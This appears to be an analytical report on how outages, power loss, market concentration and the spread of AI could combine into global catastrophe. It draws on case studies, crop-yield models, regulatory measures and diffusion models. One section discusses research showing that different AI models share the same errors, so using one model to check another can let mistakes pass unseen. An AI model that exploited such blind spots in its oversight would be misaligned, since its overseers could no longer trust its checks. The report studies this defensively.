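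| | Economy A | Economy B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of work in electricity and payments | 20% | 100% |
| AI's share of work in each of the other eight sectors | 20% | 0% |
| Simple average | 20% | 20% |
| Weighted by the number of dependent sectors | 20% | 71% |
| Output if all AI stops and nobody has a backup | 80% of normal | 0% of normal |

The right weight for each sector depends on how long a failure lasts, so an assessor would need different weights for an hour, a week and a month. Most people could manage for an hour without payment systems, but after a month many might be unable to buy food. Simply counting sectors also gives cinemas the same weight as hospitals, so a study of global catastrophe would do better to weight sectors by the number of lives at risk.

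Backups can matter as much as the weights. Suppose staff in Economy B could take over at once and keep electricity and payments running at 90 per cent of normal. If a_i is the share of each sector's work that would stop without AI, rather than the share AI normally does, Economy B's score falls to 2/28, or about 7 per cent. If Economy A had no backup, it would then be more vulnerable than Economy B, even though AI would do the same average share of work in both.

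## Whether the failure of shared infrastructure can become a global catastrophe

A single faulty update can stop millions of computers within hours. Large outages happen every year, but none has come close to killing a tenth of humanity. To become a global catastrophe, an outage would have to stop something people need to survive, in most of the world at once, for longer than they could live without it.

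### Four large outages

| Outage | Cause | What it affected | Duration | Estimated cost | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Russian military malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software | Companies in dozens of countries | Spread within hours; firms needed days or weeks to recover | About $10 billion | Each firm rebuilt its own systems |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A faulty update to security software | About 8.5 million Windows computers | 78 minutes until the company withdrew the update; about ten days until nearly all machines worked | $5 billion to $10 billion | Technicians repaired machines, often one at a time |
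| Amazon, October 2025 | An error in the automatic management of network addresses | More than 1,000 companies | Up to 15 hours | $38 million to $581 million in direct losses, by early estimates | Engineers corrected the address records and cleared the backlog |
| Microsoft, November 2026 | A dormant software defect that heavy traffic exposed | Email and related services in more than 70 countries | 23 hours 50 minutes | About $7 billion | Engineers patched and restarted servers in groups |

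The NotPetya malware copied itself through company networks and scrambled data so thoroughly that paying the ransom it demanded could not restore them. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 personal computers and 4,000 servers, which took about ten days. Staff processed orders by hand in the meantime, and Maersk's chairman said volumes fell by only about a fifth. By luck, the last intact copy of the records that controlled access to Maersk's network survived on a server in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the malware could reach it.

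CrowdStrike's software starts early and has deep access to Windows, so its faulty file crashed computers whenever they started. Many of them could not stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to visit them and delete the file by hand. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but these included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals.

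In the Amazon outage, two automated programs interfered with each other and erased the network address of a database called DynamoDB. The database still worked, but other software could not find it. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the backlog disrupted other services for much of the day. IBTimes Australia's *Billions Lost to Server Outages in 2025* puts the number of reports to the outage tracker Downdetector at more than 17 million.

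Major cloud outages are common. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a tracker that counted 18 of them at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare between January and 10 November 2026. The Microsoft outage that began on 12 November was probably the year's most serious. According to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026), a senior manager told staff that no earlier outage had left so many customers without email for so long.

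Several conditions had to coincide, much as in Mackie's house fire example. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists a hidden defect in its network gateway servers, reduced capacity, extra traffic from the meeting service Teams, and the daily peak in North American use. The defect had caused no trouble for more than three months before it coincided with the other three conditions, which would have been harmless without it.

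The failure then spread as the system sent traffic from unresponsive servers to the rest, which became overloaded too. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that more than 80 per cent of the gateway's servers were unresponsive within two hours. Servers that engineers restarted soon failed again under the waiting traffic. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) gives the 80 per cent figure for North America only. It also describes five repair steps for each server, including two restarts.

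IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) cites an estimate of about $7 billion for the total cost of the outage. Howard's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026) reports that the analytics company CyberCube expected insured losses to be below $100 million, partly because customers had other ways to work. A $10 billion outage would cost less than 0.01 per cent of annual world output, whereas Bostrom's economic threshold for devastation is a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

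### Duration, fallback and repair

Microsoft's customers mainly lost email, and most could wait or use something else. Hospitals were less able to wait. Some hospitals in Britain cancelled operations, and the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals, but staff could still treat patients using paper records. An outage of the same length would be more dangerous if it stopped the water supply.

How long people can last depends on their stocks and on what they can still produce or deliver by other means. Let S be the number of days' supply in storage, and f the share of normal need that people can still meet without the failed system. Stocks must cover the remaining share, 1 − f, so they run out after S/(1 − f) days. If repairs take R days, people run short only if:

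R > S/(1 − f)

For example, a region might store 30 days of food and still supply half its normal needs by hand during an outage. Its stocks would then last 60 days. A one-day outage would leave nobody hungry, but a year-long one would leave people with half their normal food for about ten months. If manual methods could supply 90 per cent of normal needs, the stocks would last 300 days. A partial fallback can therefore prevent a disaster even when it is much worse than the system it replaces.

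For a failure of shared infrastructure to become a global catastrophe, the outage must outlast stocks and fallbacks. A complete lack of fallback is not necessary, because half the usual food for ten months could kill many people. Losing the means of repair is one of the easiest ways for a short failure to become a long one, but it is not strictly necessary, because attackers could keep damaging a system as fast as engineers restored it.

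In all four outages, engineers still had electricity and most of the tools they needed. Microsoft's staff exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats during the repair and still struggled to keep track of what they had tried. Teams was one of the affected products, but its chats worked for most of the outage. But when a mistake disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet in October 2021, it also disabled tools that engineers would normally have used to fix the problem and slowed their access to the buildings.

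Electricity grids have a similar problem, because most power stations need outside electricity to start. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, operators restarted the system with hydroelectric plants and power from France and Morocco. Most customers had electricity again within a day. In a worldwide blackout, no neighbouring grid could supply power, so operators would have to rely entirely on plants that can start by themselves.

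Physical damage can last much longer than a software fault without causing a catastrophe. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) quotes Amazon's initial estimate that recovery would take at least a day. More than six months later, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* described damaged facilities in both countries as still mostly offline. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that Amazon gave no recovery date.

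Customers could move because Amazon had working data centres elsewhere and the Emirates allowed some organisations to send their data abroad. If every region had lost its data centres at once, customers would have had nowhere to move. The size of the area a failure affects therefore influences how long the failure lasts as well as how many people it reaches.

Digital failures can also affect food supplies. Business Standard's *Cyberattacks, tech outages in 2026* (2026) lists attacks that reportedly disrupted refrigeration at about 700 French supermarkets in October and spoiled some of their stock. But shops can replace spoiled stock within days if farms, warehouses and lorries still work. A famine would require a failure that kept reducing the food supply.

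### A world without electricity and industry

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) models such a failure, in which a sudden worldwide loss of electricity stops most industry, including the production of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. The paper suggests four possible causes: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which can destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse; an extreme solar storm; coordinated cyberattacks; and a pandemic so deadly that people stop going to work.

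Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity for transmission, are a particular weakness. Many are custom-made, and a new one takes 12 to 24 months to produce. Factories also have limited capacity. If they could make 500 transformers a year and 2,000 failed, replacing them all would take four years, even if the factories kept their power.

Moersdorf and colleagues estimate the effect on harvests in two phases. In the first year, farmers can still use tractors, because the world's diesel stocks would last agriculture about 16 months. Stored fertiliser covers about 12 per cent of normal annual use, and the study assumes a similar share for pesticides. Farmers can no longer irrigate fields with pumps that need electricity or fuel. People slaughter most livestock for food and keep only the animals they need for farm work.

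Stocks are gone from the second year. Cattle replace tractors, with one animal for every five hectares, and their manure is the only nitrogen fertiliser. By the study's figures, it supplies about 8 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year.

To predict the harvests, Moersdorf and colleagues used global maps of yields around 2010 and related them to fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. They then removed the inputs that would be missing in each phase.

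| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall in yield after stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

These four crops supply 57 per cent of the calories in the human diet. Soybeans do relatively well at first because they take nitrogen from the air and farmers can still run their machines. They lose that advantage when the fuel runs out, since machinery has a larger effect on soybean yields than any other input in the model.

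Yields fall most in the places that depend most on industrial farming. Average yields fall by almost 48 per cent in North America and Oceania in the second phase, and by about 44 per cent in Europe and South America. Parts of central Europe lose up to 75 per cent. In Africa the average loss is about 26 per cent and changes little between the phases, though many African farms produce less to begin with.

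Harvests could fall by nearly half without half of humanity starving. Cassidy and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Redefining agricultural yields* that people directly eat about 55 of every 100 calories in the world's crops, while the other 45 go to animal feed and biofuels. If harvests fell by 45 per cent and people ate everything that remained, they could still get about as many calories directly from crops as they do now, but they would lose most of their meat and milk. This assumes that no more food is wasted than usual and that everyone gets a normal share.

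Whether hundreds of millions died would therefore depend heavily on transport and distribution. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport continues, so farmers receive supplies and food reaches other people. Without transport, cities could starve while farms a few hundred kilometres away had a surplus. A long power outage would also cut off water and medical care, but the study does not cover these effects.

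The estimates could be wrong in either direction. The model leaves out modern seed varieties for lack of data, so it probably underestimates the losses. It also considers only yields per hectare, which leaves out any extra food people might grow in gardens or on new land. Its least plausible result is that rice yields would rise by more than 10 per cent without pesticides.

Trade could spread the shortage to countries whose own farms did better. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) applies the second-phase losses to a model of trade in the same four crops. In the model, most countries lose 25 to 50 per cent of their food imports. After a nuclear war between India and Pakistan that put 37 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere, most would lose 50 to 100 per cent, because the war would hit the main exporters particularly hard.

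Real imports could fall further than in the model, where a country that loses 30 per cent of its harvest also cuts its exports by 30 per cent. A country that grows 100 units of food, eats 80 and exports 20 would have only 70 units after such a loss, less than it eats, yet in the model it would still export 14. Its government might well ban exports instead, as several did during the food crisis of 2007 and 2008. Jehn and colleagues also leave out the wider industrial collapse, which would affect ports and ships.

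The first step in this pathway is the least certain. Both studies assume that electricity fails worldwide and stays off, and neither shows that a particular event would cause this. A solar storm cut power to about six million people in Quebec in March 1989, but the grid recovered in about nine hours. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the continent's grids, concluded in 2012 that a severe storm was more likely to cause a voltage collapse than to destroy large numbers of transformers. Operators can reverse a voltage collapse much faster than they can replace transformers.

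### Cloud computing, chips and AI models

Concentration makes it easier for one fault to affect many places at once. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than 62 per cent of the cloud market, according to IBTimes Australia. Chip production is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC took about 70 per cent of the world's revenue from contract chipmaking in 2025 and made the majority of the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on those chips.

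If a cloud provider such as Amazon stops running, its customers lose their services immediately. The loss of a chipmaker's factories, such as TSMC's, would take much longer to affect people because existing computers would keep working until they failed. But a new chip factory takes years to build, so a long stoppage could deprive every other industry of parts it needs for repairs.

The supply of AI models is also concentrated. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of AI deployments depend on three providers of foundation models. A defect in one model could therefore make thousands of products with different names fail together. This worries insurers, who normally rely on most customers not claiming at the same time. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance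 products and exclusions, and concluded that dependence on a few foundation models was the clearest new problem for insurance.

Insurers that price the risk of shared infrastructure failing may themselves rely on shared infrastructure. Blier-Wong (2026) warns in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* that insurers reusing the same models would depend on the same predictions and providers. An error could then make many insurers underestimate the same danger.

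Trout and colleagues think an AI catastrophe that did about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it triggered a slowdown and insurers withdrew cover. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so a $3 trillion loss would be less than 3 per cent of it. That would be a serious recession but would not by itself approach the thresholds for a global catastrophe. Financial concentration matters more to those thresholds if a crisis stops people from paying for food or repairing essential services.

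### Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

A company can protect itself against one provider's outage by keeping a second AI model ready. The second model offers less protection against bad decisions if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using results from more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice results, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

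Other researchers have found the same tendency with different methods. Goel and colleagues developed a measure of similarity that accounts for accurate models often agreeing because they are right, and found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved (*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 2025). Jiang and colleagues gave different models open-ended requests and found that they often produced strikingly similar text (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025).

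When a company uses one model to check another, errors that the models share can go unnoticed. Suppose each model is wrong on 10 per cent of four-option questions, and staff look only at questions on which the models disagree. If the errors are independent and the wrong choices random, both models give the same wrong answer to 0.33 per cent of questions. If instead both are wrong on 5 per cent of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those, the figure is 3 per cent, so staff miss nine times as many errors.

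Errors of this kind may occur while a system appears to be working normally. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes a model that assesses loan applications and becomes less accurate as a bank attracts a new kind of customer. The model still assesses every application on time, so a monitoring system that checks only whether it is running detects no problem. A record of past outages would omit such failures, even if they affected every bank that used a similar model.

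None of the three experiments tested models that run a power grid or water supply. Two models that miss the same examination question will not necessarily miss the same fault in a pumping station. Even if they do, sensors, fixed safety limits and human operators may catch it. Still, the results undermine the assumption that buying models from several companies is enough to make their errors independent.

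### How regulators measure dependence

Financial regulators have the most developed measures of shared dependence, because they have to identify banks whose failure could damage the whole system. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores large banks in five equally weighted categories. The last column below gives rough counterparts for a technology supplier, though the Committee does not use these.

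| Category | Example for a bank | Possible counterpart for a technology supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total loans, investments and other exposures | Number of people whose essential services use the supplier |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms | Number of other suppliers that depend on it |
| Substitutability | Payments handled and assets held for clients | Time customers would need to replace it |
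| Complexity | Value of privately traded derivatives | Time engineers would need to find and repair a fault |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on customers in other countries | Number of countries that would lose service at once |

A bank's score in each category is its share of the total for a worldwide sample of large banks. A bank whose scores average at least 1.3 per cent normally counts as globally important and must hold extra capital.

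A bank that nobody could replace can still have an average score below the threshold. The Committee caps the substitutability score at 5 per cent, so this category can add at most 1 percentage point to the average. A bank that handled all the world's payments but scored only 0.3 per cent in each of the other four categories would average 1.24 per cent, just below the threshold. National supervisors can use their judgement to add such a bank to the list. In assessing catastrophic risk, a supplier that is essential and impossible to replace should count as critical whatever its other scores.

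The European Union and the United Kingdom now apply similar ideas to technology suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, supervisors decide which suppliers are critical. They consider how a supplier's failure would affect financial stability, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

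In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. In July 2026, Shelby still described the designation of major cloud and AI companies as expected by commentators. Both regimes are about finance, so a supplier could be vital to water companies or food distributors without qualifying under either.

British financial rules also require firms to consider how long customers could cope. Firms must identify their important services, set an "impact tolerance" for each (the greatest disruption they consider tolerable), and show that they could stay within it in a severe but plausible scenario. This comes close to comparing R with S/(1 − f). Shelby proposes including AI in these tests, grading each AI system by how critical and how replaceable it is, and rehearsing how to carry on without it.

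Competition authorities use a simpler measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A market with one company scores 100², or 10,000. American authorities treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

In late 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 29, 20 and 13 per cent of the cloud market, according to the research company Synergy. If 38 smaller companies had 1 per cent each, the index would be:

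29² + 20² + 13² + 38 × 1² = 1,448

The cloud market would therefore fall below the threshold, although the failure of any of the three largest companies would affect users around the world. For AI models, three providers with 80 per cent of deployments between them would score at least 2,133, the figure for equal shares. The index was designed to judge competition and does not measure what customers use a service for or how quickly they could replace it.

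### Suppliers behind suppliers

A market can look diverse even when its companies all depend on the same supplier. If ten companies each sell AI assistants to a tenth of the world's hospitals, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for assistants, which is the sum of the squared percentage market shares, is 10 × 10², or 1,000. But if eight of the companies use one foundation model and the other two each have their own, the index for models is 80² + 10² + 10², or 6,600. If all three models run on one company's cloud, the index for cloud providers is 10,000. A hospital that bought a second assistant as a backup could still lose both at once if they shared a model or cloud that failed.

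Microsoft's outage exposed some dependence of this kind. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both recorded errors in the tools that connect their AI systems to Microsoft 365. A company could have bought its AI assistant from either and still been unable to search its email with it because of a fault at Microsoft.

Regulators need a map of the supply chain to find these hidden links, because market shares and the Basel indicators don't reliably reveal them. EU rules take a step towards this by requiring financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts, including the subcontractors behind critical services. British rules require designated suppliers to identify the key companies their own services depend on. If regulators combine the records of many firms, they can find a supplier that no single firm would recognise as critical to the whole sector.

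Even a complete register of contracts would omit some shared weaknesses. Much software includes free components, and competing products may rely on the same encryption method, so a weakness in either could affect companies with no supplier in common. An inventory of software components can reveal some of these links. Disconnecting a supplier in a planned exercise can reveal others and test whether staff can keep an essential service running without that supplier.

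## Whether adoption outpaces defence

Regulators need time to find a hidden dependence and rehearse its failure before most people rely on the technology. How much time they have depends on how fast people adopt the technology and how fast protection follows.

### Two centuries of adoption

New technologies have usually taken decades to reach most countries. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. In an earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) found that this acceleration occurred throughout the past two centuries.

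A technology can reach a country early and still be little used there. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) therefore estimates adoption lag and depth of use separately, for 25 technologies in 139 countries. The adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, averaged 42 years. Depth of use is how much the country uses the technology once it has arrived, allowing for differences in income.

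| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag | Average depth of use, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years | 75% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 49 years | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 48% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 47% |

Adoption lags have shrunk most outside the West. By these estimates, a technology invented a century after another has a lag about 53 per cent shorter in Western countries and 65 per cent shorter elsewhere. But the gap in depth of use between Western and other countries is wider for recent technologies than for old ones.

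The figures probably overstate the acceleration. A study published in 2017 cannot include a 50-year lag for a technology invented in 1983, because a country that slow would not have adopted it by then. Comin and Mestieri could also estimate the lag reliably for only 65 per cent of their country-technology pairs.

Some recent technologies have spread slowly too. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extend the data to 31 technologies and find average lags of 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars. The lag for 4G mobile networks was only two years, but that figure counts everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. Online services can spread even faster. The United States produced more than 70 per cent of the world's generative AI traffic at launch and only about 25 per cent a month later.

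### Generative AI, the personal computer and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming found that generative AI has gained users faster than the personal computer (PC) or the internet did, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. In their survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, nearly 40 per cent used generative AI for some purpose by late 2024. At work, it had spread about as fast as the PC.

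These comparisons count users rather than hours of use. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparisons also ignore cost, since a PC was a major purchase and anyone can try a chatbot for free. They point out that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. They think generative AI may have spread much more slowly than the PC when measured by hours of use.

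More people use AI now, but most still don't use it every day. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62 per cent of respondents used it at work or at home in May 2026. Nearly 90 per cent of those users used it every week, but only a quarter used it every day, or about 15 per cent of everyone surveyed. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow", because workers use it in many occupations, but in most of those occupations fewer than half of workers do.

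### How well people predicted AI's progress

Governments and companies prepare for the progress they expect, so defences may come late if progress is faster than they forecast. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
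| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI published its AI's solution to one in September 2026 |
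| Large effects on economic output and jobs | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The accurate forecasts were about the wider economy. Defence is harder when AI advances faster than most forecasters expected but the economy does not, because attackers can use new capabilities at once, while the organisations that need protection change no faster than before.

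Forecasters did better over shorter periods. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points.

Todd attributes some of his errors to not fully appreciating that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. Small adoption figures early in a technology's spread are easy to misread in the same way.

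### The gap between adoption and protection

The delay between a technology's adoption and protection against its harms is a better indicator of danger than the speed of adoption. A technology that spreads quickly is not especially dangerous if its safeguards spread with it. Asbestos spread over decades and still harmed many people, because protection came much later.

A simple model shows how speed and delay combine. Economists have described diffusion with an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, since Zvi Griliches used it in 1957 for the spread of hybrid corn among American farmers. Growth is slow at first, fastest when half of the eventual users have adopted the technology, and slow again near the end. If t is the number of years since that halfway point and r is the growth rate, the share of eventual users who have adopted is:

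A(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−rt))

Adoption takes about 4.4/r years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. That is 4.4 years when r is 1 per year and 44 years when r is 0.1.

Suppose protection, such as training, repairs, rules or backups, follows the same curve L years later. The unprotected share at any time is A(t) − A(t − L). It peaks midway between the halfway points of the two curves, when t = L/2. Putting that value into the formula gives:

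largest unprotected share = tanh(rL/4)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as rL grows. With a two-year delay, the largest unprotected share is about 46 per cent when r is 1 and about 5 per cent when r is 0.1.

| Time for adoption to rise from 10% to 90% | Protection 6 months later | 2 years later | 5 years later | 20 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 years (r = 1) | 12% | 46% | 85% | Over 99% |
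| 15 years (r = 0.3) | 4% | 15% | 36% | 91% |
| 44 years (r = 0.1) | 1% | 5% | 12% | 46% |

The number of people unprotected at the peak depends only on the product of r and L. A technology that spreads ten times more slowly therefore leaves just as many people unprotected if protection also takes ten times as long. Protection might take that long when the harm stays hidden, as it did with asbestos.

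The speed of adoption matters when harm depends on how many people are unprotected at once. Suppose a computer worm spreads by contacting four random households from each infected household, and infects those that use the technology without protection. When 46 per cent of households are unprotected, each infected household infects 1.8 others on average and the outbreak grows. At 5 per cent, each infects 0.2 others and the outbreak dies out. If harm instead strikes users one at a time, as most accidents do, total harm may be much the same whether adoption is fast or slow. With a two-year delay in protection, each user is unprotected for two years in both cases.

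Surveys put generative AI use at nearly 40 per cent in late 2024 and 62 per cent in May 2026. If the surveys are comparable and everyone eventually adopts it, r is roughly 0.6. With a two-year delay in protection, the unprotected share would then peak at about 29 per cent. This figure counts people who use AI for any purpose, however trivial, so it is weak evidence about hospitals or power grids.

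The model has other limits:

- The logistic curve describes how many people use a technology, not how much they use it. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, find that technologies do not follow it once the amount of use counts.
- Protection may never catch up. If it levels off at 80 per cent of users, a fifth of them stay unprotected. It may also come before adoption, in which case there is no gap.
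- The delay may depend on the speed. Rapid adoption can expose problems sooner and pay for repairs, or it can overwhelm the people who make them.
- Victims need not be users. The model fits harm from relying on a technology better than harm from its misuse.

### Attackers, defenders and the time to repair

The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders benefit first from a new capability. Attackers can keep a large lead even when a fix exists. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected most vulnerable machines within about ten minutes, although Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier. NotPetya, the malware that crippled Maersk in 2017, spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months before. In both cases, defence lagged because owners were slow to install the fix.

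Defenders eventually caught up without restricting access to computers. In their reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan credit safer browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster repairs, and rewards for people who report flaws. Organisations working on defence also funded much of the development of fuzzers and similar bug-finding tools, which helped make the tools mainly defensive.

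This history is good evidence that free access to a powerful tool does not necessarily favour attackers for long, but it is weaker evidence about attacks too destructive for defenders to learn from.

AI has made finding software flaws much faster. Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders early use of its models, and the project later grew to around 200 organisations. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that it found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. Someone must still check and repair each flaw, and Anthropic has acknowledged that human researchers could become a bottleneck.

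Repair times depend heavily on whether people already rely on the faulty system. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The discovery cut the estimated effort to break HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's developers withdrew it from the US standards process the next day. They could act so quickly because HAWK was still a candidate, whereas replacing a method built into millions of devices takes years.

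Developers can give defenders a head start by keeping their best models private, but the head start may be short. Suppose publicly available models trail the best ones by four months, in line with Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate, and a hospital needs a year to strengthen its systems. Attackers could have eight months with a comparable model before the hospital is ready. The four months would still help if the hospital, or the companies that supply its software, could use the private model during that time.

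### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Cryptography protects bank payments and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve. Researchers have known since the 1990s that a powerful quantum computer could solve some of them. In 2024 the US standards institute, NIST, completed three replacement standards, known as post-quantum cryptography. Semafor's *Cryptography must prepare for quantum computing, Google warns* reports that Google wanted cryptography to be ready for quantum computers by 2029.

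AI then shortened the timetable. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Three US agencies had already judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Encryption Scare*.

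The defence therefore existed before the weaknesses became known, but most of the world had not yet adopted it. OpenAI and Anthropic had planned to move their systems to the new standards over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Even two rich companies that know exactly what is wrong may need six months or more. A water company with old equipment and no access to the findings will probably need longer. Moving to the new standards also cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded and might decrypt later.

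Outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. Anthropic published separate papers on 30 November about the mathematics behind the new standards. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, explains that a group of independent cryptographers found no practical way to use those results against the standards. However, their review did not cover the weaknesses the companies are keeping secret.

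The government and the companies seem to have disagreed about what to do next. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. A pause is attractive because any new discovery could leak long before defenders had replaced the affected systems.

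Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because adversaries could make similar discoveries anyway. The joint statement repeats this argument. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports the argument, but they have some of the world's most capable models, so their success is weaker evidence that less advanced rivals could do the same.

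Much of the disagreement is about how far behind those rivals are. If they are three months behind, a pause would soon leave defenders without warning of weaknesses that attackers could find. If they are five years behind, most organisations might finish replacing their systems before anyone else discovered more weaknesses.

### When faster adoption reduces risk

Slow adoption is dangerous when the technology is a defence. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If encryption had spread more slowly, more people would have banked and shopped online without it.

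A defence can also protect people who have not adopted it. In the worm example, where each infected household contacts four others, an outbreak shrinks once more than three-quarters of households have protection. Raising protection from 70 to 80 per cent cuts the average number of new infections per infected household from 1.2 to 0.8, so the outbreak shrinks instead of growing. A rise from 20 to 30 per cent slows the outbreak but does not stop it.

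AI could help defend organisations that cannot afford many security experts. Kapoor and Narayanan want schools, hospitals and other weakly defended organisations to use AI to test their systems by simulating attacks. Slow adoption of AI would delay these tests.

Spreading a defence quickly can also create a shared weakness. The CrowdStrike update that stopped about 8.5 million computers in July 2024 was meant to protect them. If the company had sent it to 1 per cent of those machines first and waited an hour, the fault would have stopped about 85,000. The drawback of waiting is that, when an update works, the other 99 per cent of machines are protected an hour later.

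## Whether uneven adoption protects anyone

A company that sends an update to 1 per cent of machines before the rest limits the damage if the update is faulty, because the other 99 per cent don't have it yet. Similarly, the places and sectors of a society that don't use a technology can look like a reserve that would survive its failure. For example, a farmer who ploughs with oxen could still plough if every computer in the world stopped.

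Whether such a reserve exists depends on what happens to people who don't use the technology. Let u be the share of humanity that uses it, d the share of users who die in a disaster, and e the share of non-users who die. The share of humanity that dies is then:

u·d + (1 − u)·e

If a technology kills only its users, the death toll cannot exceed the number of users, so a technology used by only 5 per cent of people could not kill a tenth of humanity. But if it also kills 10 per cent of non-users, it could reach that threshold with almost no users.

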